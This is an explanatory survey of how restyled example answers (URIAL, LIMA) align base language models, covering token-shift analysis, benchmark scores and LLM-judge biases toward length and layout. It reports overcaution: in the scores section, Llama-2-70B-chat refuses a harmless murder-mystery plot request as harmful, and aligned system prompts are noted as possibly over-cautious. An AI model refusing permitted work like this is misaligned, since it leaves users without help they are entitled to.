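# Restyling example answers: openers, lists, length and disclaimers in prompts and fine-tuning data

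## Base models, example answers and what restyling changes

Restyling means rewriting an example answer to change its form but keep its substance. Researchers restyle the examples in a language model's prompt, and also the answers in its training data, to make the model behave like an assistant. The rewritten answers tend to look alike, with a friendly first line, a numbered list, a closing summary or a word of caution. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known prompt of this kind, URIAL, which combines three restyled answers with a short description of the assistant. Models generally score better with restyled examples than with plain ones. It is less clear which features of the rewritten answers cause the improvement, and whether the words of caution lead a model to hedge unnecessarily.

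### What a base model does with a question

Developers first pre-train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model. An aligned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the two usual steps in this further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model to make high-ranking answers more probable.

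For a base model, a bare question is the beginning of a document, and many documents that begin with a question never answer it. A log of search queries continues with the next query, and a forum post goes on to explain why the poster wants to know. Lin and colleagues report that a base model typically repeats the question, makes up extra ones, adds context around it, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use the example of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may follow with a request for a cake recipe. The behaviour also appears in a recent small model, Ministral-3-3B. When Barolo ran its base and instruction-tuned versions side by side, the base version continued the instruction as text, while the tuned version answered it.

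Hewitt and colleagues compared the answers of Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, with those of the same model after fine-tuning on instructions and answers. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where equal quality would give 50%. Figures like this come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better one. LLM judges are much cheaper than human raters, but they may favour longer answers, as Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) note in *Long Is More for Alignment*.

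Fine-tuning is one way to close the gap. The other is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone. An exemplar is a question together with its answer. If a few exemplars come before the new question, the document alternates between questions and answers, so the most probable continuation is an answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, or in-context alignment when the goal is assistant behaviour in general.

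A model that continues a pattern of questions and answers can also pick up the length, layout and tone of the exemplars' answers. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked the answers a model gave after plain exemplars, even when those answers contained no factual errors. Answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better structured, more engaging and more polite, so the team rewrote its exemplars to match.

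Some newer base models answer questions even without a template, a fixed wrapper of text that marks who is speaking. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had a judge decide whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without one, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the questions without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already mixed question-and-answer text into the pre-training data.

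Exemplars can even hurt a "base" model that has already seen a lot of assistant-like text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 23.8% when given four exemplars first. So the benefit of an example answer depends on how much of this text the model has seen, and results from a 2023 model may not apply to later ones.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and the LIMA data

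The idea that example answers might mainly teach a model style goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Under its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. In other words, the base model can already produce many kinds of text, including good assistant answers, and alignment training selects those answers. If this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

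Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Human raters found the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

The way the team put the 1,000 examples together suggests that style may have mattered. They wanted varied questions but similar answers, all in the style of a helpful AI assistant. They took 750 examples from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50, with light edits, from an existing collection of language tasks. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, were written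 in the first person, or referred to other answers. They removed links and images from the rest but kept lists and code. In the wikiHow articles, they changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". They aimed for a uniform tone in their own 200 answers, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it. Their preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model, perhaps because acknowledging the question works as a first step of reasoning.

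The answers are not entirely uniform. The wikiHow answers average 1,811 tokens and the hand-written ones 334. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to check a slightly larger version of the dataset and found that only 99 of 1,030 answers open by rephrasing the question.

Zhou and colleagues also did not separate style from quality. They trained some smaller models on filtered Stack Exchange answers and others on unfiltered ones, and the models trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale. But the filters removed weak answers along with badly styled ones. The judge's instructions also reserved the top score for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so an answer could gain a point through its layout alone.

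Hewitt and colleagues offer more direct support for the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA answers without the questions. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against the normally tuned model, up from 2.4% for the base model. The link between question and answer must already have been in the base model. Separately, they found that the base model gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a random other answer 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did (77.4%).

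In their next experiment, they fine-tuned models only on poems, or only on worked arithmetic problems. These models still learned to answer general requests, with win rates of about 23% for Llama-2-7B, far above the base model, even though the training answers looked nothing like an assistant's. A model evidently does not need examples in the right style to start answering. The right style may still account for some of the gap between 23% and 43%, though the two sets of training data also differ in many other ways.

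Critics of the hypothesis have mostly objected to the word "capabilities". *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". It tested models from the Llama and Mistral families on benchmarks with objective answers, and their scores kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, roughly following a power law. In mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts, a handful of examples gave the models an assistant's style but left their scores far below their best.

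Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of the quarrel on loose terms. They replace these with the length of a computer program:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

Here T is a task, δ the score to reach, θ the model's weights and P a program that may use those weights. Under the hypothesis, a pre-trained model makes a short program sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. A small training set, a small change to the weights and a well-designed prompt all count as short programs, so evidence from all three bears on the hypothesis. In the experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong results on some tasks. But reaching the best performance of a model with pre-training alone typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes,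 and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude.

This version of the hypothesis is easier to defend, but it implies less about style. A short program can contain facts or methods as easily as style, and 151 kilobytes can hold about 25,000 words of English. The hypothesis also doesn't settle whether the useful part of an example answer is its form, and a close look at such an answer shows why that is hard to determine.

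### One answer, restyled

One of the URIAL exemplars uses the question "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?" For contrast, Lin and colleagues give a plain answer that only lists names, "Solar energy, wind energy, …". To restyle it, they start with an engaging restatement of the question, list each point in the form "[n]. [topic]: [details]", and end with a short, conversational summary. The table shows the parts of the finished answer.

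| Feature | What it consists of in the renewable-energy answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | A greeting, "Absolutely", and a line announcing the most common types | 14 |
| Numbered topics | Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower, geothermal energy, biomass energy | 9 |
| Details after each topic | For solar, that panels make electricity "without any moving parts, noise, pollution, or damage to the environment" | about 185 |
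| Closing | Every source has advantages and challenges, together they are "our best hope", and the user is welcome to ask more | about 40 |

The opener is almost entirely form, since it expresses agreement to the request and contains no facts about energy. The numbering is also form, because the same five names could be listed in one sentence, separated by commas.

Details make up about three quarters of the answer, and nearly all of them are information that the plain answer lacks: that wind turbines can pump water as well as generate electricity, that geothermal heat can warm buildings directly, and that biomass can become biofuel. The template requires these additions because it has a slot for details. More content also means more chances of error. The claim that solar panels do no damage to the environment ignores mining and manufacture, an error that a bare list of names would not contain.

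In the closing, the invitation to ask further questions is tone, while the remark about advantages and challenges is a vague claim. This answer has no safety reminder, but the other two URIAL exemplars each have one. One of them asks how a detective can obtain a confession without violating the suspect's rights. Its answer ends with a disclaimer that intimidation and coercive tactics are illegal and unethical, which is also a claim about the law.

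Automated restyling can also change an answer's content along with its style. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to restyle answers with an opening sentence, a list and a summary. They also told it to make the listed points "lengthy and sufficiently detailed" and to include additional explanations with the summary. One of their exemplars explains how to make coffee in a French press. The original was already a numbered list with a topic for each step, so adding a list could not have improved it. The new version has a cheerful opener, a closing summary and fuller steps. The original, as excerpted in the paper, calls for one tablespoon of coffee, while the restyled step gives a ratio of one tablespoon to 4 ounces of water and advises the reader to adjust it to taste.

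Layout can add content even when nobody has rewritten the answer. The prompt in one hand-written LIMA example asks for "an interesting fact about geography", but the answer introduces several facts and lists them in bullets.

So when a model gives better answers after seeing restyled exemplars, the cause could be the friendlier tone, the clearer layout, the greater length or the extra information. To test layout alone, an experimenter would have to compare the five names in a sentence with the same five names in a numbered list. To test the extra information, they would have to put the 185 words in an ordinary paragraph, with no opener and no numbers. Lin and colleagues changed all of these features at once when they moved from plain exemplars to URIAL, and they also added a description of the assistant.

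## Where base and aligned models choose different words

Lin and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models, word by word, to find out what alignment training changes. The models mostly chose the same words. Where they differed, the words were often greetings, connectives and warnings, and the team used words like these in the restyled answers that serve as URIAL's exemplars. The team also took the result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is a bigger inference to draw from it.

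### Ranking the aligned model's words

The aligned model first answers a question q by greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs its most probable next token. This produces an answer with tokens o₁, o₂ and so on. At each position t, the base model receives the question and the aligned model's answer so far (q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers rank the tokens by that probability and call the rank of oₜ, the token the aligned model chose, the base rank.

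A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. Suppose someone asks "What is the capital of Peru?" and the aligned model answers "Great question! The capital of Peru is Lima." The table applies these categories to the answer, using made-up ranks and counting each word and punctuation mark as one token.

| Answer so far | Aligned model's next token | Base rank | Position |
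|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Great | 60 | Shifted |
| Great | question | 1 | Unshifted |
| Great question | ! | 2 | Marginal |
| Great question! | The | 1 | Unshifted |
| Great question! The | capital | 1 | Unshifted |
| Great question! The capital | of, Peru, is, Lima and the full stop, one at a time | 1 each | Unshifted |

Eight of the ten tokens are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. The base model does not write the answer itself. It ranks "question" first because "Great" already comes before it.

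### Which words shift, and where

Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 examples through Llama-2-7B and its aligned version, Llama-2-7B-chat. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. They also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. Across the three pairs, they put the shifted share at 5–7% in their analysis and 5–8% in their conclusion.

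The shifted words correspond closely to the parts of a restyled answer. "Hello", "Thank" and "Great" open it. "Here" and the numeral "1" start lists. "However", "Instead", "cannot" and "sorry" often belong to refusals or corrections, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", begins a closing reminder. The facts are mostly at unshifted positions. In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were unshifted.

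The categories are coarse, though. Asked who created Superman, the aligned model wrote "two American comic book" and then "artists", with a probability of 48%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third at 13%, so the position counts as marginal. The choice mattered little here, because the aligned model was about to mention both professions. But the two words differ in content, and the position would count as marginal even if the choice had mattered.

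Lin and colleagues also used a finer measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole sets of probabilities. If P(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the base model's, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It is large if the aligned model strongly favours a token that the base model considers unlikely. For example, a greeting with a probability of 0.9 in the aligned model and 0.01 in the base model adds about 4.0 to the sum (with natural logarithms). If the base model's probability were 0.8, the greeting would add only about 0.1.

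The average divergence fell as the answers went on. After about the fifth token, the aligned model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and late in an answer the base model's probability for that choice could come close to 1. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, with the largest differences in roughly the first ten tokens.

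### Why a count of words can mislead

Agreement on 92% of tokens may overstate how much of alignment is style. Much of the agreement arises because the base model is always continuing text that the aligned model wrote, and a sensible half-finished answer leaves few sensible ways to continue. When the same base model wrote answers on its own in experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, it lost nearly every comparison with a fine-tuned version, so a base model can agree on 92% of tokens and still write much worse answers.

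The fall in divergence has the same problem. Alignment training may well matter most at the start of an answer, but the base model also has more of the aligned model's text as context at each later position. Lin and colleagues argue that a base model must already have the knowledge it needs, because it can answer fluently once it has a prefix such as "Thank you for asking! The". That is a fair conclusion about knowledge, but fluent answers after a prefix are weaker evidence that the two models would behave alike.

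The two models also received different prompts. Llama-2-chat had its official template, with a system prompt instructing it to be safe, respectful and honest. The base model's prompt had only plain headings for the question and the answer. Some of the shifted warnings and refusals may therefore come from that system prompt rather than from training.

Counting tokens also doesn't measure how much each one affects the answer. After "Sorry", an answer usually becomes a refusal, and after "Sure" it usually doesn't. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) use this in *Nudging*. They found that base models have low confidence at the positions where alignment changes the word. In one comparison, when the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the aligned model chose a different one more than 90% of the time. So they generated answers with a large base model and inserted one word from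 a much smaller aligned model whenever the base model's confidence dropped below a threshold.

About 10% of the output came from the small model. With this help, the average score of Llama-2-70B on 11 benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above the 56.7 of its own aligned version. In one example, the base model answered a subtraction problem at once and got it wrong. When the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and got it right. Some of the inserted words could have carried content, since the method inserts them wherever the base model is unsure. But that can't easily explain the result on a task that involves joining the last letters of words, where the large Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7% and its small aligned helper 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%. The large model apparently already had the ability but needed the small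 model's words to use it.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems. In one trained version, next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 98% of positions, yet the training raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from about 8% to about 25%. The team then had the base model write, but used the trained model's choice at fewer than 4% of tokens, and this recovered the whole gain. Using the base model's choice at about 5% of tokens while the trained model wrote removed the gain.

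Lin and colleagues' categories would miss most of the differences between the two Qwen models. The positions where the models differed substantially together determined whether the model solved the problem. Yet at more than 90% of them, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three, so they would count as unshifted or marginal.

Which kinds of words shift also depends on the training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' method to models trained for reasoning, and finds that reinforcement learning mainly changed the parts of the output relevant to mathematical and procedural reasoning. Greetings and list starters probably shift in chat models because chat training rewards good manners and clear layout.

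### Separating style from ability

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the output layer of a base model to imitate the aligned model. This layer is the last step, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They reasoned that changing it can alter the choice of words but not the earlier processing. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

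| Version | Grade-school maths, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Base model with retrained output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Aligned model | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, nearly all on TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common misconceptions), and about half in mathematics. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it recovered only two thirds of the improvement on TruthfulQA.

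In one example, changing the style of the answer corrected the base model's method but not its final total. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices, ignored the quantities and answered $203. With the retrained output layer, it wrote "To find the total cost" and worked out $204, $160 and $330 correctly, but then gave their sum as $894. The aligned model gave the right total, $694. At the first digit of that total, where the aligned model wrote 6, the base model's first choice was still 8, even when given the aligned model's correct working.

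Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to equate "superficial" with the output layer. Retraining that layer takes a lot of information and still gives poor accuracy, and they found much shorter ways to adapt a model. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of the same kind of maths problems. That is far too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo3 must have learned it in pre-training. Llama-2-7B gained almost nothing in mathematics from the URIAL prompt, so how much a prompt helps evidently depends on what the base model has already learned.

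Open-ended questions provide similar support. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that base models, given example answers and rough hints about what to include, produced answers that resembled an aligned model's answers as closely as those resembled each other. The hints matter, though, because choosing what to include is part of answering well. *LIMO* (2025) extends the argument to difficult reasoning, claiming that a few hundred detailed solutions are enough if the model already has the relevant knowledge.

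*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* provides the best evidence that style and ability can improve separately. In Llama-3 models, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The paper also compared a copy of Llama-3-8B trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with a copy trained on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged pairs of their answers to those same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's only 0.24% of the time. A judge this unreliable on maths is a poor guide to whether a restyled answer is better in substance.

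### When training adds something new

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something, or it may just have become more reliable. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise, but the base model should catch up given many attempts.

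*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that the base model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Both results favour at least the hypothesis's claim about where abilities come from, but they are hard to make conclusive. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as a solution that the base model would never find in any number of attempts, and no experiment can run unlimited attempts.

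The results differ when the training data contain something the model could not have produced itself. The 2025 experiments showed that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can introduce new patterns of reasoning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave some guidance on a few problems that the model had always failed. Once the model could sometimes solve them, there were correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward, and pass@256 improved more consistently than without the teacher.

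Alignment can also change a model's decisions where style can have almost no effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted people's choices in bargaining and other repeated games, using the probability each model gave to a single decision word, such as "accept" or "reject". The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models had the same plain prompt, the base model was still better five times as often as it was worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of predictive accuracy across hundreds of psychology experiments, and showed that more predictable output could not be the only cause.

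In such cases, post-training seems to change how a model uses its knowledge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions as they judged whether statements, some containing "not", were true. A simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly from every model's internal states, yet several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this information. Post-training corrected those answers. The knowledge came from pre-training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the correction depended on weights in the middle layers, well before the model settles on its wording. On a different task, telling human-written from AI-written German texts, the same kind of training made the answers less accurate on average, although the models' internal states separated the two classes well.

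## The URIAL prompt and its scores

The URIAL prompt consists of a preamble and three exemplars, 671 words or 1,011 tokens in total, followed by the user's question. With this prompt, three base models from 2023 scored close to their aligned versions on the URIAL team's own benchmark, and two of them scored higher. Llama-2-7B was the only model the team also tested with plain exemplars. It scored far higher with URIAL, but the two prompts differed in more than style.

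### The prompt from top to bottom

The preamble is about 100 words long and begins by presenting the document as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. The rest, based on the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, forbids harmful or illegal content "even if it may be helpful", and allows it to refuse some controversial topics.

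Lin and colleagues also added that answers should be "well-structured and provide detailed information" and have "an engaging tone", neither of which is in the Llama-2-chat prompt. A description of the style therefore comes before any exemplar. They left out the instruction not to share false information when the assistant doesn't know the answer, although they do forbid "fake" content.

In the exemplars, one heading marks each query and another marks each answer. Three backticks mark the start and end of each text. The new query has the same layout, and the model continues from the last answer heading. The team chose this Markdown-style layout because it performed best.

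| Question | Opener | Body | Close | Words in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best way to torture a friend who stole money | "Hi!", sympathy and a refusal | Advice to talk to someone trusted, or to report a crime | A reminder that violence has serious consequences, then "I hope it helps!" | 79 |
| How a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights | "Hello!" and a statement that interrogations must stay within the law | Six numbered techniques, such as building rapport and staying silent | A reminder about rights, law and ethics, then an offer to answer more questions | 186 |
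| Common types of renewable energy | "Hello! Absolutely" and a line announcing the list | Five numbered types with details | A short summary and an invitation to ask more | about 250 |

Lin and colleagues write that their exemplars affirm the query, list items or steps in detail, and end with an engaging summary that includes safety disclaimers, but none of the three exemplars does all of this. All three greet the user, but only the energy answer affirms the request outright. The harm answer declines and has no list. The detective answer ends with legal and ethical reminders but doesn't summarize its six techniques. The energy answer has a summary but no warning.

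The harm answer contains several of the words the team had found to shift between base and aligned models: "sorry", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". A plain refusal would have been "Sorry, I cannot answer this." The restyled refusal is more polite and also suggests two better things the user could do, so here too the restyling added content.

Base models copy these forms closely. When a user asked for a Bloody Mary recipe, Llama-2-7B with URIAL began with "Hello!", gave six numbered steps and ended with "I hope this helps!" The user then asked how to make the drink more special. The second answer also began with a greeting, listed nine suggestions and closed with "Remember, the key is to experiment". In the exemplars, "Remember" introduces a warning, but here it introduced encouragement. URIAL handles follow-up questions by adding the earlier exchanges to the prompt as further exemplars.

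Some results published under the name URIAL come from other versions of this prompt. AI2, the research institute that ran the project, now recommends two later versions of about the same length, one labelled "safer" and the other "no refusal".

### Why a fixed prompt is cheap to reuse

The URIAL prompt adds about a thousand tokens before every question, but the model needs to process them only once because they never change. A model of this kind computes a set of internal values for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. The software running the model can therefore store the values for the URIAL text and reuse them for every new question, which avoids the large amount of computation needed to process the text from scratch each time.

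vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a documentation page for one such program, explains the procedure. The program cuts the text into blocks and identifies each block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. Two requests can share a stored block only if they are identical up to the end of that block. A new question at the end of the prompt therefore leaves the stored exemplars usable, but a changed word in the preamble would make the program recompute everything after it. Reusing the blocks doesn't change the model's output.

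Fixed exemplars have an advantage over retrieved ones because the program can prepare them in advance. The retrieval method that Lin and colleagues used for comparison searches 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for the ones most similar to the new question and uses those as exemplars, so they differ from question to question. Caching the URIAL prompt still takes up memory, though, and the model uses the stored values for every token it writes.

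### How just-eval-instruct scores an answer

To test the prompt, the team assembled just-eval-instruct, a benchmark of 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. It has 800 ordinary requests, with 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from the LIMA test questions and 80 from MT-Bench. The other 200 are harmful requests from two safety datasets.

On a scale of 1 to 5, an LLM judge rates the answers to the ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and the answers to the harmful ones on safety. The overall average gives the six aspects equal weight. The code in AI2's *just-eval* uses a March 2023 version of GPT-4 for the first five aspects and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, for safety. The judge sees the question and one answer, without a reference answer, and gives a short reason for each score.

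Lin and colleagues wanted separate scores because a single overall score may favour long or polite answers for unclear reasons. Separate scores make it easier to see what has improved, but three of the six aspects directly reward features that restyling adds. Clarity covers how well-structured an answer is, depth covers its level of detail, and engagement covers whether it sounds natural and human. The preamble calls for the same three qualities, so a high score on these aspects may mean only that the model followed the style. That benefits users who like the style but doesn't make the answer more correct.

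The judge's scores for different aspects also seem to influence each other. One user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery and didn't want "to rehash old tropes". Llama-2-70B-chat refused, saying it could not promote harmful activities. The base model with URIAL greeted the user and listed ten ideas. The last five repeated one sentence with a word or two changed, in which the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character.

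GPT-4 credited this list with "10 unique ideas" and gave it 5 for every aspect, including factuality, even though it noted that the list contained no factual information. The refusal got only 3 for factuality, although GPT-4 found no factual errors in it. The factuality scores apparently followed GPT-4's general opinion of each answer. The refusal deserved a low score for helpfulness, but GPT-4 was also very generous to a numbered list that repeated itself.

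The team checked the GPT-4 judge against people. Annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of its reasons, and its verdicts agreed with human pairwise choices 87.8% of the time. On 100 questions, people preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL to its instruct version in 20.0% of cases and the instruct version in 8.9%. For Llama-2-70B, they preferred URIAL in 16.5% of cases and the chat version in 8.4%. More than 70% of the comparisons for each model were ties, so the high rate of agreement is weak evidence that people and the judge like the same features. These human comparisons also tested URIAL against aligned models, where the differences are small, rather than against plain exemplars, where the judge's scores differ most.

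### The scores

The table gives the main averages. The team used compressed versions of both 70-billion-parameter models, with 4 bits per weight.

| Model | Prompt or training | Average score | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No exemplars | 2.90 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain exemplars | 3.18 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | Retrieved exemplars | 3.72 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.33 | 200 |
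| Llama-2-7B | Chat version | 4.47 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.63 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruct version | 4.44 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B | No exemplars | 3.33 | 167 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL with one exemplar | 4.62 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.74 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B | Chat version | 4.67 | 258 |

An eight-exemplar version made Llama-2-7B safer but lowered its other scores.

The averages are close together at the top of the scale. Llama-2-70B with URIAL is only slightly behind a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 4.80. GPT-4 was more helpful (4.86 against 4.72) and more factual (4.90 against 4.65), but the Llama model was more engaging (4.85 against 4.61), which offset most of the difference. The open models remained weak in mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues expect fine-tuning to remain necessary for such tasks.

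### Where the gain over plain exemplars comes from

For Llama-2-7B, replacing plain exemplars with URIAL raised the average by 1.15 points. The gain was very uneven across the six aspects.

| Aspect | Plain exemplars | URIAL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.97 | 4.29 | 2.32 |
| Engagement | 3.23 | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Depth | 2.67 | 3.88 | 1.21 |
| Helpfulness | 3.32 | 4.22 | 0.90 |
| Factuality | 3.56 | 4.16 | 0.60 |
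| Clarity | 4.33 | 4.81 | 0.48 |

Safety accounts for a third of the total, which is unsurprising because URIAL has a preamble with safety rules and an exemplar that refuses a harmful request. That exemplar meets the standard for the top safety score, which goes to an answer that "does not entertain the malicious intent" and redirects the user or holds back harmful details. Engagement and depth, the aspects closest to a friendly tone and a detailed list, account for more than another third.

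Safety also complicates the comparison with retrieved exemplars. Lin and colleagues conclude that well-written, stylistic exemplars work better than exemplars chosen for their similarity to the question. But more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval comes from safety, where the retrieved exemplars scored 2.17. On the other five aspects the lead is much smaller, with URIAL averaging 4.34 and retrieval 4.03. The retrieval prompt also had no preamble, so the choice of exemplars may not explain all of the remaining lead.

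The one-exemplar test kept the preamble and the energy answer but removed the other two exemplars, so the prompt no longer contained a refusal or a closing warning. Llama-2-70B still scored 4.88 for safety, up from 1.50 with no preamble or exemplars. This model evidently didn't need an example of a refusal in order to refuse. The safety rules in the preamble are the most likely source of the gain, though the energy exemplar may have helped by establishing that a polite assistant writes the answers. Overall, the preamble and this exemplar added 1.29 points for this model, compared with 1.41 for the full prompt.

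Length may also explain some of the score gains, but not all of them. Llama-2-7B's answers more than doubled in length when URIAL replaced the plain exemplars, and the added room for detail probably helped the depth score. But plain exemplars had cut the same model's answers from 162 words to 87, and its average score still rose. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored higher than the chat version, though its answers were a third shorter. With one exemplar instead of none, its answers were slightly shorter but scored far higher.

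URIAL's lead over the 70B chat version is only 0.07 points, however, and some of it may come from the chat model's faults. Lin and colleagues ran the aligned models with their recommended system prompts, and they acknowledge that these prompts may make a model too cautious. Refusals like the one about the murder mystery would have lowered the chat version's average regardless of how URIAL's answers were styled.

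The team also tried three different exemplars with Mistral-7B. The average score was 4.64, against 4.63 for the default set, and the answers were again about 186 words long. So the prompt's performance doesn't depend on these particular questions about torture, interrogation and energy. The test can't show that the style is responsible for the scores, because the prompt still included the preamble and the test didn't compare restyled answers with plain ones.

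Direct comparisons suggest that URIAL's advantage over aligned models is mostly in presentation. AI2 published results comparing URIAL with an aligned version of the same model on the AlpacaEval questions. For all three models in the score table, URIAL won more often than it lost on helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement. On factuality, it lost slightly more often than it won with both 7B models, and won and lost equally often with Llama-2-70B. In the separate just-eval-instruct scores, URIAL was ahead on factuality with both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, but that lead may come partly from the judge's tendency to score factuality higher for answers it otherwise rates well.

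The original experiments make a good case for the URIAL prompt as a whole but can't isolate the effect of restyling. Other researchers have since tested the prompt's components in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024), which separates the layout, preamble and exemplars, and in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024).

Another limit is the age of the models. Llama-2 and Mistral-7B both date from 2023, and much of the later work on in-context alignment still uses them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran just-eval-instruct on both models in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, and Hua and colleagues tested RIDE on the 7B versions of both and on OLMo-7B. A newer base model may already answer questions without exemplars, as the Qwen2.5 models do in mathematics. It would probably start well above Llama-2-7B's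 2.90, leaving less room for URIAL to improve its score.

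## What automated judges reward: length and markdown

LLM judges produced the URIAL scores, and restyling changes length and layout, which such judges may reward regardless of content. URIAL's three exemplars made Llama-2-7B's answers much longer than plain exemplars did, and two of the three contain numbered lists. If the judges do reward length and layout in themselves, they confound the comparison, because part of URIAL's gain would have appeared even if the new answers were no more useful.

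### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

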